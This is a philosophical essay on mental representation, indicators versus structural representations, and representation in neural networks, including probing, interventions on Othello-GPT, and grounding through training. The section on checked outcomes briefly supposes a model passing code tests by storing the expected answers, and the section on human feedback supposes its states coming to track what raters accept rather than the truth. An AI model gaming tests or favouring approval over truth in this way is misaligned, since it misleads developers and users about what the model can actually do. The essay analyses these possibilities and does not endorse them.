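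Every spring in the series is homomorphic with weight, because any change in its length corresponds to a change in weight, even if many changes in weight leave its length the same. Nirshberg and Shapiro's key premise is that the springs differ only in how coarse they are. A map of Madison that showed only the lakes would still represent Madison, and they think the switch still represents weight in the same way. They conclude that an indicator is a limiting case of an icon.

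They also argue that indicators and icons face the same difficulties, including whether content has any causal role. If an experimenter stimulates the fly-detecting cell in a frog when there is no fly, the frog flicks its tongue anyway, so the cell's link with flies seems to make no difference to the flick. The metal strip in a thermostat, which O'Brien treats as an icon, has the same problem. If someone glues the strip so that it can't bend, its shape still controls the furnace, whatever the temperature. In both cases, the correspondence affects only whether the response succeeds.

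The other difficulty is that one structure can match many things, so matching alone doesn't determine what it represents. Defenders of icons usually answer that content depends on what the system uses the structure for. Nirshberg and Shapiro point out that Dretske gives the same answer about the frog's cell. They add that a thermostat's strip would do nothing to keep a room warm if someone installed it in a washing machine. If use determines content on both accounts, resemblance loses much of the advantage its defenders claimed for it.

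The difficulties that indicators and icons share are weak evidence that they are a single kind, since different kinds of things can have the same problem, as novels and films can both be too long. The series of springs is better evidence, but it concerns only the springs and doesn't show how a scale uses them. Since Nirshberg and Shapiro themselves give so much weight to use, indicators and icons might still differ in kind because systems use them differently.

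### Receptors that meet the requirements for a map

Facchin agrees that indicators and icons belong in the same class but draws the opposite conclusion. He assumes, with Ramsey, that receptors are not representations. His key premise is that some receptors meet all four of Gładziejewski's requirements for icons (shared structure, guidance of action, decouplability and error detection). If so, meeting the requirements is not enough to make something a representation, and icons fail the job description challenge as receptors do.

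Decouplability seems the hardest requirement for a receptor to meet, since a thermometer shielded from the air stops indicating the air's temperature. Facchin finds examples of decoupled receptors in simple robots. In one experiment, robots had to gather cubes into clusters. Each robot had proximity sensors on its sides but none in front, and it turned away from any cube it sensed. If it ran straight into a cube, it pushed the cube along without sensing it. When it later sensed another cube at its side, it turned away and left the first cube near the second. Facchin argues that the sensors guided the pushing while decoupled from any cube, because the robot went on pushing only while they detected nothing.

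Another robot had to follow a moving target with a camera. When the target was out of view, random activity in one of the robot's touch sensors made it spin round and search. Facchin's example of error detection is a robot that Bovet described in 2007. It compared its expected sensory states with its actual ones and moved in response to the difference.

These robots fit the wording of the requirements better than the purpose behind them. While a robot pushes a cube, its side sensors are correctly silent because there is no cube beside it, but they are not standing in for the cube in front. Bovet's robot learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, and Facchin says that it was decoupled from the reward when it set out. But it isn't obvious that any of its sensory states had the reward as a target, whereas a traveller can use a map while away from the place it depicts.

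Facchin's example of an imaginary smoke detector avoids this problem. In an ordinary optical detector on the ceiling, rising smoke deflects a beam of light onto a sensitive surface, which closes a switch and sets off the alarm. Suppose that fires in a certain building also produce heavy, poisonous fumes that stay near the floor after the fire is out. The fumes never reach the detector, but people need the alarm to keep ringing until the ventilation has cleared them. An engineer therefore puts a capacitor, which stores electrical energy, between the switch and the alarm. It charges while the fire burns, then slowly releases its energy and keeps the alarm ringing. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more energy in the capacitor, so the stored energy indicates the amount of fumes.

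Suppose each minute of fire produces fumes that take three minutes to clear and stores enough energy in the capacitor to ring the alarm for three minutes. After a ten-minute fire, the alarm rings for half an hour and stops as the last fumes disappear. If the fumes and the energy both fall at a steady rate, half of each remains after 15 minutes. So the capacitor shares structure with the fumes, and the alarm depends on this match, although the fumes never touch the device.

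The engineer then adds two parts so the device can detect errors: a timer that cuts off the alarm, and a metal strip that bends and stops the timer if the room gets hot. If the strip doesn't bend in time, there was probably no fire, so the timer silences the alarm. The capacitor now meets all four requirements. Yet Facchin says it is only a battery for the alarm, and that we can understand the whole device without mentioning representation.

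A defender of icons could accept the capacitor as a very simple icon. Facchin replies that adding the timer and the strip doesn't change how the capacitor works, so it is hard to see how they could turn it into a representation. This is a good argument against requiring error detection, but it leaves open whether the capacitor already stood in for the fumes. Calling the capacitor a battery explains why the alarm rings for half an hour, but not why that is the right length of time.

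Facchin doubts such an appeal to success is enough. A gun is less reliable the more often its firing pin moves without a pull on the trigger, so the gun's success also depends on a correspondence, yet few people would call the pin a representation. He also points to beliefs that help people by being false. Some psychologists have found that a mild bias towards optimism goes with better mental health, and an optimistic belief is still a representation. These cases show that success does not always require accuracy, but they do not show that the capacitor is like a firing pin. Facchin relies on intuition for that claim, and says Ramsey and Gładziejewski relied on it too.

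### One state or the relations among states

All three arguments depend on a system's *having* states that share structure with something. The main reply is that a system with an icon must *use* the relations among those states, whereas a system with an indicator uses only its current state. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski illustrated this in 2017 with a thermostat whose strip takes a different shape at each temperature. The shapes come in a jumbled order, so the strip's shape at 33 degrees is more like its shape at 17 than its shape at 34. The thermostat would still work as long as each shape led to the right action.

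Suppose that a thermometer controls a greenhouse, and that an engineer replaces it with a jumbled one and reconnects the switches:

| Temperature | Usual length | Jumbled length | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 2 cm | 4 cm | The heater comes on |
| 20° | 4 cm | 6 cm | Nothing |
| 30° | 6 cm | 2 cm | A window opens |

The plants do equally well with either thermometer, so the switches use only the present length. Suppose a recorder also works out how much the greenhouse has warmed by subtracting an earlier length from a later one. With the usual thermometer, each rise of 10 degrees adds 2 cm. With the jumbled one, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees adds 2 cm, but a rise from 20 to 30 takes away 4 cm, so the recorder registers a sharp fall. The engineer could give the recorder a list of the right answer for every pair of lengths, but then it would no longer use the differences between them.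 The usual thermometer's column is an indicator for the switches and an icon for the recorder, so on this view the difference in kind is between two uses, and one state can have both.

In *Understanding Structural Representations* (2024), Artiga similarly asks whether a system would do worse if the match between relations became weaker while each state still corresponded to the right thing. He imagines a cell in a cricket's ear that fires 50 times faster with ultrasound than without it. If a drug made it fire 100 times faster instead, the cricket would escape from bats just as often. The relation between the two firing rates therefore does not help the cricket.

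Nirshberg and Shapiro answer that a jumbled set of states may still resemble its object if we know how the system reads it. In their example, adapted from the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn, the four middle cells in a sheet of 16 in the visual cortex are switched on and form a square. The same cells could lie in a single row or be scattered, and still represent a square if the brain treated the right ones as neighbours.

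That is a good reason not to judge an icon by its appearance, but it supports the reply about use. In cases like Kosslyn's, the brain processes two cells as representing neighbouring places, however far apart the cells are. In the greenhouse, nothing uses the 6 cm column to represent a temperature between two others. If it is enough that some way of reading the states would reveal a match, even one the system doesn't use, then by Newman's argument the column's lengths match almost anything. Nirshberg and Shapiro accept that vervet monkeys' calls, taken as a set, are not an icon of the predators' heights. They say only that each call on its own resembles the presence of a predator, and the cricket's cell does that too.

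Facchin has a different answer. He accepts that the order of the strip's shapes may not matter to how the thermostat works, but says that their order in time must. If a room warms from 10 to 20 to 30 degrees, the strip must go through the corresponding shapes in the corresponding order, or the thermostat will malfunction. He concludes that every receptor exploits a shared structure, because its states must change in step with those of its target.

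However, the order in time can be wrong only if some state is wrong when it occurs. Facchin discusses a chemist who takes litmus paper out of a solution and then dilutes the solution. The acidity changes and the paper's colour does not, so the two sequences no longer match, but only because the present colour is out of date. Artiga's test requires us to weaken a relation while keeping each state correct, which we cannot do for a thermostat's order in time. The order therefore adds nothing to what the thermostat's individual states already explain about its success.

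The plant clock is harder to classify. Its leaves turn when the clock reaches a certain state, and nothing in the plant seems to compare two states to work out, for example, how long it is until dawn. In this respect the clock is like the thermometer with its switches. But on a day without light, each state of the clock is produced by the one before, not by the sun, and it occurs at the right time only because the intervals between the clock's states match those of the day. If a plant's clock had a cycle of 26 hours, it would be two hours late after one day of darkness and six hours late after three. A thermometer doesn't drift like this, because the temperature sets each of its states afresh. So the clock relies on relations among its states to produce the right state, but not to draw conclusions from those relations. Facchin's capacitor belongs with the clock, since its energy has to run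 down at the same rate as the fumes disperse.

Planning a route is a much clearer case. Artiga's example is a traveller who uses a map to get from Paris to Berlin. Suppose she can go through Cologne or Frankfurt. On the map, the legs through Cologne measure 4.0 and 4.8 cm, for a total of 8.8 cm, and the legs through Frankfurt measure 4.8 and 4.2 cm, for a total of 9.0 cm. She therefore goes through Cologne. If the printer had put Cologne's dot too far to one side, its legs might have measured 4.4 and 5.0 cm, and she would have taken the longer route through Frankfurt. The dot would still have stood for Cologne, and every other dot for its own city. She would have chosen wrongly only because the distances among the dots were wrong.

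### What would make a representation mental

Morgan concludes that receptors and icons both represent, because both can guide behaviour as maps do, but that neither is distinctively mental. If a mallow's clock fully meets both definitions of representation, the definitions don't capture what is special about thought. He reports that Ramsey agreed in discussion that plant clocks might count as structural representations. Ramsey cared whether a system uses something as an inner stand-in, not whether it has a mind.

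Morgan therefore accuses Ramsey of applying two standards. Ramsey rejects receptors because they take no part in anything like learning or inference, but he accepts Car B's groove, which takes no part in them either. This criticism is fair about learning and inference, although Ramsey could still appeal to the groove's shape. Facchin would apply the stricter standard to both and reject both. He leaves open whether other types of representation, such as the inputs and outputs of a computation, can meet the challenge. Nirshberg and Shapiro claim only that either both count as representations or neither does.

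Requiring a mental representation to be usable when its target is absent does not exclude receptors or the mallow's clock. The requirement is a natural one, given cases like the philosopher Andy Clark's example of someone on holiday in Rome who counts the windows of her flat in New York. It is hard to see how she could do this without something in her head that stands in for the flat. But Morgan points out that the mallow's clock also works without the sun, and nobody thinks the plant is remembering or imagining the dawn. Receptors in the early visual cortex that detect simple features also seem to become active when people form mental images.

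The traveller and the plant still differ in an important way. The plant's clock keeps running in the dark, but it always concerns the present time, and the plant cannot set it to a future time to see what would happen. The traveller in Rome can think about her flat, her office, and how either would look with the windows bricked up. Morgan agrees that words such as "offline" and "anticipation" need a more demanding sense to mark out the mental. He thinks the explanation is more likely to come from research on memory and imagination, which has found that the brain partly re-enacts perceptual activity. If so, detectors would be among the components of thought, even though detecting is not itself thinking.

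### Artiga's classification and the analog proposal

Artiga thinks the debate has gone badly partly because people use "structural representation" for different things. He distinguishes five definitions, each of which keeps most or all of the demands of the one before and adds another:

| What the system does | Example |
|---|---|
| Uses single states that correspond to the world thanks to a homomorphism | A cricket's ultrasound cell |
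| Uses relations among its states | A bee that links a colour with nectar |
| Has a part that responds to those relations | Neurons that fire in step for features of one object |
| Performs several mathematical operations on its states | An insect that compares a remembered view with the present one |
| Uses the structure offline | A rat that plans a route |

Artiga says the critics are probably right that detectors are structural representations under the loosest definition. A definition that requires the use of relations excludes the cricket's cell and many other detectors, but it still includes some very simple learning. When a bee learns that yellow flowers contain nectar, a connection forms between its state for yellow and its state for nectar. The connection is useful because it corresponds to a real link between the color and nectar. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers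 in a garden pink. The bees that feed there learn to associate pink with nectar and are confused when the paint comes off. Their states for pink and nectar were accurate, but the relation between those states was misleading.

The bee probably has no separate part that responds to the strength of this connection. Such a part may exist in the human visual system, which has to keep track of which colour goes with which shape when a person sees a yellow circle and a green square. According to one hypothesis, the neurons for "yellow" and "circle" fire in synchrony, and other neurons detect this. But this relation only ever means that two features belong to the same object. An insect looking for food does something richer when it compares a stored view from a place where it has fed with what it sees now, and moves to reduce the difference. Biologists disagree about how it calculates the difference,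 but the proposed methods combine several operations, such as averaging and subtraction.

Defenders of structural representation want a definition that picks out a distinctive kind of state, one that clearly represents *because* a system exploits its structure. Artiga has two doubts about whether any of these definitions can do this. The first is that the stricter definitions may succeed for another reason. Detectors depend on a structural correspondence in some broad sense, yet they are not clear cases of representation. The inner maps that rats use to plan routes are clear cases, but rats also use them offline, which many philosophers already regard as a mark of representation. Offline use, rather than structure, may explain why these maps are clear cases.

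This argument works best with the loosest definition, since the cricket's cell doesn't exploit a structure in any stricter sense. The bee does, but few people would call its association of yellow with nectar as clear a case of representation as a map. So using relations is probably not enough for representation. Offline use is not enough either, as Facchin's capacitor suggests, and in planning it is hard to separate from using relations. A rat that compared two routes without using any relations among its place cells would have two lists of places and no way to tell which route was shorter.

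Artiga's second doubt is whether the strictest definition describes a natural kind, whose features tend to occur together. A body clock can work offline for days although it is only a detector of the time, and a system could perform complicated operations on its states without ever using them offline. "Structural representation" may therefore be a label for several different abilities that happen to occur together in the rat. This matters for a general science of such representations, but less for explaining how the rat finds its way, since someone explaining that can describe each ability separately.

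Another recent proposal is that structural representation is analog representation. In a sense of "analog" that Morgan takes from the philosopher David Lewis, a magnitude in the vehicle varies in proportion to a magnitude in the thing represented, as the length of a thermometer's column varies with the temperature. If the proposal needs this sense, it would replace Artiga's list with a single feature. But it would divide the cases differently from the reply about use, because the column is analog whether a switch responds to one length or a recorder subtracts one length from another. It would also have trouble with the London Underground map, which it would exclude because no length on the map is in proportion to any distance, even though it would count a thermostat's strip as a structural representation.

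## Indicator content in artificial neural networks, 1986–2026

Ramsey's doubts about receptors began with artificial neural networks. Such a network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, and passes on a number that depends on the total. During training, a program compares the network's output with the correct output, changes the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody decides what the *hidden units*, which lie between input and output, will respond to. If they have content, it comes from training, so they are a good test of Dretske's idea that a state can acquire through learning the function of indicating something.

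### NETtalk's hidden units

In 1986 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg presented NETtalk, a network that learned to read English aloud. It took in seven letters at a time and gave the sound of the middle one, which a speech synthesiser played. The network had 80 hidden units between the letters and the sounds. After training on a transcript of a child's speech, it got about 95 per cent of the sounds right. Sejnowski and Rosenberg then recorded the average activity of the hidden units for each of 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" as in "cat", and grouped the patterns that were most alike. The vowels formed one large group and the consonants another.

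Ramsey thought the hidden units were only receptors, although they seemed to represent vowels and consonants. They respond to certain letters and affect the next layer, much as a gun's firing pin passes on a pull of the trigger. Because networks were becoming popular as models of the mind, he concluded that cognitive science was moving back towards behaviourism, which explains what people do without mentioning inner representations.

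Paco Calvo Garzón and Ángel García Rodríguez replied in 2009 that networks can exploit shared structure just as classical programs do. In a separate argument, they claimed that the states of a classical program count as inputs, outputs or models only in relation to a cognitive agent, so classical theories fail Ramsey's challenge too. If this second argument works, it shows that classical programs lack representations, but not that networks have them. The first argument would help NETtalk more, but the grouping of its hidden patterns does not show that the network used the similarities among them. Its output units might have responded to each pattern separately, as the switches in a greenhouse can respond to a jumbled thermometer.

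Ramsey returned to the subject in 2017, complaining that researchers now called any causal step between a network's input and output a representation. The representational theory of mind, he wrote, was becoming the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts the complaint and answers it with a stricter definition of representation and a defence of the experiments researchers use to find out what a network's states do.

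### What a probe can show

The commonest of these experiments uses a *probe*, a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property out of a network's internal activity. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs, and a researcher wonders whether it also registers indoor scenes. She runs it on several thousand photographs, notes which ones show the indoors, and records the activations, the numbers that one layer produces for each photograph. She trains the probe on some of these records and tests it on the rest. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, gives each activation a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations, w the list of the probe's weights and b a constant, it computes:

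w · h + b

A positive total counts as "indoors" and a negative one as "outdoors".

If the probe does better than chance on photographs it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the scene. Yetman measures this as *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains given Y. If half the photographs show indoor scenes, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the probe is wrong about one in ten photographs of each kind, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reading carries about 0.53 bits. This is much weaker than Dretske's strict definition, which requires the remaining uncertainty to be zero.

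The network may still not use the information. Dogs appear outdoors more often than cats, so the network could be using the scene as a clue, but grass and sky might also affect its activity without affecting its answers. The probe is not part of the network, just as Shea's scientist, who reads a map in the colours of an animal's neurons, is not part of the animal. The problem is worse in large networks. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, report a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between a model's activations and a given property grows with the size of the model.

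To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, researchers make an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activity. With a linear probe, they can reverse the reading by moving the activations to the mirror-image position:

h′ = h − 2 (w · h + b) w / (w · w)

Suppose a layer has only two activations, 3 and 1, and the probe's weights are 1 and −1, with b = 0. The reading is 3 − 1 = 2, which means "indoors". The formula changes the activations to 1 and 3, so the reading becomes −2, or "outdoors". If the network now answers as it would for a similar photograph taken outdoors, it was using the information the probe found, but if its answer stays the same, it wasn't.

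Jacqueline Harding combined these methods in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). She proposed that a pattern of activity represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

1. Information: the activity carries information about the property.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: the activity can be wrong about the property.

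A probe tests whether a network's activity carries information about a feature of the input. To test whether the network uses this information, researchers remove it from the activity and see whether the network performs worse. To test for misrepresentation, they change the activity so that the probe gives a false reading, and see whether the network behaves as if that reading were true.

### Othello-GPT

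The best-known application of these methods, by Kenneth Li and colleagues in *Emergent World Representations* (2023), was to a small network trained on records of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained the network, Othello-GPT, on about 20 million games generated by a program that chose legal moves at random. The network's input was a list of squares in order of play, without the rules or a picture of the board, and its only task was to predict the next move.

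After training, the network's preferred move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory cannot explain this, because the researchers also trained a new copy without any of the games that began with just one of the four possible opening moves, and its preferred move in games with that opening was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

The list of moves given to such a network determines the position, so the list itself carries the information that a certain square is black, even by Dretske's strict definition. A powerful enough probe could compute the position on its own, and its success would not be evidence about the network. Li and colleagues therefore compared the trained network with one whose weights were still random. A probe with a hidden layer misread 26.2 per cent of squares in the random network and only 1.7 per cent in the trained one. Training had put the position into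 a form that a small probe could read, but linear probes, the simplest kind, still misread more than 20 per cent of squares.

Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg explained that failure later in 2023. Li and colleagues had trained their probes to classify squares as black, white or empty, but the network's activity distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Linear probes that Nanda and colleagues trained on that distinction were almost always right. A researcher's first guess about what a state indicates can therefore be wrong even when the state indicates something very similar.

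The interventions were more revealing. Li and colleagues picked one square in each of 1,000 test positions and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's reading for that square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Changing one square can change which moves are legal. Suppose black is to move, a4 is empty, b4 and c4 are white, and d4 is black. Black can play at a4, because this traps the two white discs. If d4 were white and e4 empty, that move would trap nothing, but black might gain a move at d3, which would trap the disc on d4 if d5 were black. The intervention reduced the average number of errors in the predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well for boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

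By Harding's criteria, the activity for a square represents what is on it. The probe shows that the activity carries information about the square, and the interventions show that the network uses that information. The case for misrepresentation is a little weaker. After an intervention, the network predicts moves for a board that differs from the actual one, but the experimenters caused that difference. A mistake that arose without intervention would be better evidence. Researchers could look for games in which the activity for some square is wrong and the network then predicts an illegal move that would have been legal if the probe's reading had been true.

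It is also odd to say that Othello-GPT's states are about the world, because at most they concern positions in a game, which are as abstract as the numbers in an adding machine. The training games involved no physical board or discs, only a program that tracked positions and printed moves.

### From Dallas to Sacramento

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which includes a similar intervention on the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model that can write about ordinary things. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin". To follow the steps in between, they trained a second network to break the model's activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to occur with a recognisable topic. "Dallas" activated features connected with Texas, which combined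 with features connected with capitals to produce "Austin".

The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and put in features from a sentence about California. The model answered "Sacramento". With features for British Columbia it answered "Victoria", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople".

This is better evidence of an intermediate step than a probe could provide, because each replacement changed the answer as one would expect from its supposed content. The researchers also found a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step one, so the model did not depend on the Texas features alone. They reported that their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the sentences they tried it on.

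Yetman's definition would probably count the Texas features as a representation. He requires that a state carry information about something, that the system be able to exploit this information, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour concerning that thing, and that the state help cause the behaviour. He does not require the behaviour to succeed. A map of Toronto is still a map even if a traveller always holds it the wrong way round and reliably gets lost by following it. But Yetman deliberately leaves open what a model's states represent. The features might concern Texas the place, or only the word "Texas" and the words that tend to appear near it.

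### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that systems which learn only from text cannot learn meaning. They imagined two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well, and when A describes a catapult for coconuts, it can reply with the sort of praise B used to give. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

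According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Bender and Koller define *form* as anything observable in language, such as marks or sounds, and *meaning* as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Their octopus example included a prediction about what such systems would be able to write, which turned out to be wrong, since chatbots readily give advice about bears. But their claim about meaning does not depend on that prediction. An octopus that had overheard a thousand conversations about bears might send excellent advice, but it would still have had only signals to work from.

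*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that a speaker's intentions determine which meaning an ambiguous word has. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but on this view what she said is false because she meant the animal. The paper argues that a language model has no such intention, so nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about. It extends the argument to unambiguous words, since any string of letters could have meant something else in another language.

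Their conclusion concerns what models write, and it could be true even if a model's internal states had content. A rat may represent a light even though it can't say anything about it. Bender and Koller's challenge is harder to set aside this way, because the internal states also developed in response to only text.

### Functions from training

Stevan Harnad asked in 1990 how the symbols in a computer could mean anything in themselves, when a program can connect them only with other symbols. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Present-day networks compute with lists of numbers, or *vectors*, instead of symbols, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version of Harnad's problem the *vector grounding problem*. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), they tried to solve it with the kind of theory that Dretske began. The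 published version (2026) sets two conditions for a solution. A system's internal states must stand in appropriate causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

They think text can satisfy the first condition. People write about Texas partly because of what Texas is like, so their writing carries information about the place, and a model that learns from it adds another link to the chain. The chain is long, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Rhee draws a more cautious conclusion from the same facts, that models have at most a derivative kind of reference inherited from human speech. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a person's thoughts about uranium also depend on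 what other people said. The content of those thoughts is still not derived in the sense that matters for Harnad's problem, since it does not depend on how anyone now interprets her.

Sight and touch would not solve the problem by themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of such recordings would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still be predicting the next item in a record that people had made.

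The condition about selection is harder to meet. Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. A prediction counts as right if it matches the text. If most of the collection named Houston as the capital of Texas, training would reward the model for predicting "Houston". In their 2023 version, Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore thought that prediction alone would normally give a model's states functions that concern only language.

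Further training with human feedback could give some of a model's features the function of carrying information about the world. Raters rank several of the model's answers to a question, following instructions that favour truth among other things. Developers train a second network to predict these rankings, then change the model's weights so that its answers score better. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that success at this stage depends on how the world is. If features for Texas help the model to give true answers, they survive the training partly because of the information they carry, and so acquire the function of carrying it. Most such features presumably exist before any rater sees an answer, but on Dretske's theory, as Rupert states it, success need only maintain a connection, not create it. If the model then says that Houston is the capital of Texas, it has failed in one of its functions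 and so has misrepresented something. This is true however often the model makes such errors, just as a mouse that mistakes most crows for hawks still misrepresents them.

Landau and Keren note that a model is a little like Swampman because it has no evolutionary past, but that on Shea's theory learning can also supply functions. Learning within a single conversation is a more doubtful source of functions. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a few worked examples in a user's request can give a model a temporary function, such as translating correctly. The examples set a standard, but the model's weights do not change, and nothing survives because it met the standard while something else failed to. It is therefore hard to see how selection is involved.

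Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the whole approach. A frog whose detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so flies help determine which detectors survive. A language model's states survive if its sentences satisfy the people who read them. In his view, the model's history is therefore connected to the world indirectly, through the raters. He concludes that theories that explain the frog lose their force when applied to language models.

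This objection can't be right as it stands, because Dretske's own account of concepts also relies on someone else's knowledge. When an adult teaches a child to recognise birds, the adult determines which of the child's internal states survive. The child can see the birds and the model cannot, but if the objection is only that someone else's knowledge comes between the learner and the world, it also applies to much of human education.

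The raters' mistakes raise a more serious problem. Suppose they compare a true answer with a false one 1,000 times and prefer the false one 100 times because it is a popular belief. A state that tracked the truth would earn a reward 900 times, while one that tracked what raters believe would earn it every time. Shea argued that a frog's internal state does not represent the dark patch on its retina. The same reasoning would make it the function of the model's states to indicate what people will accept, since a true answer is rewarded only if raters approve of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the developers asked for truth, but the function would then come from the developers' intentions, which on Shea's theory cannot explain original content.

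### Checked outcomes and tools

Since about 2024, developers have also trained models on tasks whose outcomes a program can check. A mathematical answer must match a known result, for example, or code must pass a set of tests. If the code is meant to sort a list of names, the reward depends on what the code does when it runs, not on whether a rater finds it convincing. If an internal state helps the model anticipate what the code will do, training preserves the state for that reason.

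Rewarding code for passing tests removes the raters' beliefs from the chain, but it leaves a gap between the reward and its purpose. If the tests use only three lists, code that stores the three right answers will pass without being able to sort anything. Training then selects for passing the tests, and the states it favours may indicate what the tests contain. Dretske's magnetic bacteria raised the same difficulty. More varied tests narrow the gap, as feeding in many different ponds would for a frog, but no finite set of tests will close it completely.

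Many systems in 2026 can also use tools to search files, run programs and read the results before choosing what to do next. Suppose such a system is investigating why a website is down. It opens a log, finds that a disk is full, deletes some old files and checks the site again. The disk's present condition caused the words in the log, so the system's states carry current information about that particular disk. A model that only continues text about disks lacks this information. If developers train the system on whether the site comes back, states that indicate a full disk will survive training because disks really were full. The system may also find that the site is still down and try something else, which meets Gładziejewski's requirement that a system be able to detect its errors.

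Adding tools to a finished model would not have this effect on its functions. In a post about their article, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a language model attached to a robot gains no new power to refer just because another part of the system moves around. The model's training has to connect perception, action and success. They think this is starting to happen in robots that use, for example, Google's Gemini Robotics models, which learn from images, language, joint positions and records of the robot's movements. They also ask whether the content in a tool-using system belongs to the language model, a planning component, or the whole loop of actions and results over time. In the website example, the log stays on the computer and the record of earlier steps may be in a separate memory, so the state that indicates a full disk could easily extend beyond the network.

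Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that such histories can explain how anything first comes to represent. She distinguishes natural information, such as the information smoke carries about fire, from the statistical patterns a network extracts from data, and distinguishes both from states whose content guides what a system does. Dretske appeals to learning, but Wu objects that a system can learn to use an indicator only if it already has the right causal organisation, so his theory assumes part of what it should explain.

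This objection is stronger against human feedback than against Dretske's rat, because raters have to represent what they are judging, while the mechanism that strengthens whatever led the rat to food does not have to represent the light. A program that checks whether a website responds is more like the rat's mechanism, although a person wrote it and decided that the site ought to respond. Wu also requires that a mistake count as a failure within the system, not just for an observer. A system that tries again when the site stays down comes closer to meeting this requirement than a chatbot whose false answer affects only its reader.

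### Whether the firing pin passes too

A state could meet Harding's three criteria and also have the right sort of history. Unfortunately for anyone who hopes that this would answer Ramsey, a firing pin does as well:

| Test | Firing pin | Othello-GPT's state for one square |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Its movement makes a pull on the trigger very probable | A probe can read the square from it |
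| Use | The gun will not fire without it | Changing it changes the predicted moves |
| Misrepresentation | If a jolt moves it, the gun fires as if someone had pulled the trigger | If experimenters alter it, the predictions fit a board that is not the real one |
| History | The gunmaker installed it because it moves when the trigger does | Training kept it because it helped to predict moves |

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, makes a similar comparison with a PID controller, the kind of circuit that holds an oven at a set temperature. Engineers also tune the controller to guide successful behaviour, and he asks how the two cases differ. A defender could reply that the controller's content is only derived from the engineers' purposes, but that would not show that the network's states do more than relay signals.

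The difference must lie in how the states work together. The pin has one effect. In the Othello example, changing the state for d4 from black to white removes black's move at a4 and may add one at d3, depending on the states for e4 and d5. The wheels of a combination lock also depend on one another, but the lock can only open or stay shut. Othello-GPT's states contribute correctly to predictions all over the board, even in positions that could never occur in a game. An engineer could describe every step without mentioning squares, as she could with Ramsey's family tree of meaningless symbols. But to explain why the predictions are legal moves, she would have to say that each state stands in for a particular square. Ramsey accepts such states as representations because they belong to a model that the system uses.

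So his argument does not count against these states, though the reason is not that they are good indicators. Judging from one sentence about capitals, the case for the Texas features is weaker. They combined with other features to produce the answer, which a mere relay from "Dallas" to "Austin" would not need to do. The case would be stronger if the same features also helped the model to name the state's neighbours or work out a route across it. More human feedback or better tests might settle whether the features are about Texas or about what people will accept about Texas, but they would not strengthen the case in the same way, because a state that only passed "Dallas" along would be a relay in either case.

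## Iconic content in language models, 2021–2026

Othello-GPT's states count as a model because they work together to stand in for a board, but a board has only 64 squares. Language models deal with much larger domains. Since 2021, researchers have found that the activity inside such models has a layout rather like that of colours, places and dates. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks when a layout of this kind would represent the things it resembles. (He is not the Williams of Williams and Colling.)

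### Words as points

If a layer of a network has *n* units, its activity at any moment is a list of *n* numbers. We can treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with *n* dimensions, called *activation space*. With two units, we could plot the points on graph paper. The largest of the Llama-2 models, which Meta released in 2023, needs 8,192 numbers for each point, so nobody can draw its space, but distances work in the same way. The distance between points p and q is:

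d(p, q) = √((p₁ − q₁)² + … + (pₙ − qₙ)²)

Suppose a layer with two units puts "town" at (1, 2), "city" at (2, 2) and "income" at (7, 10). The distance from "town" to "city" is 1, and the distance from "town" to "income" is 10. Words with similar meanings also tend to lie close together in real models.

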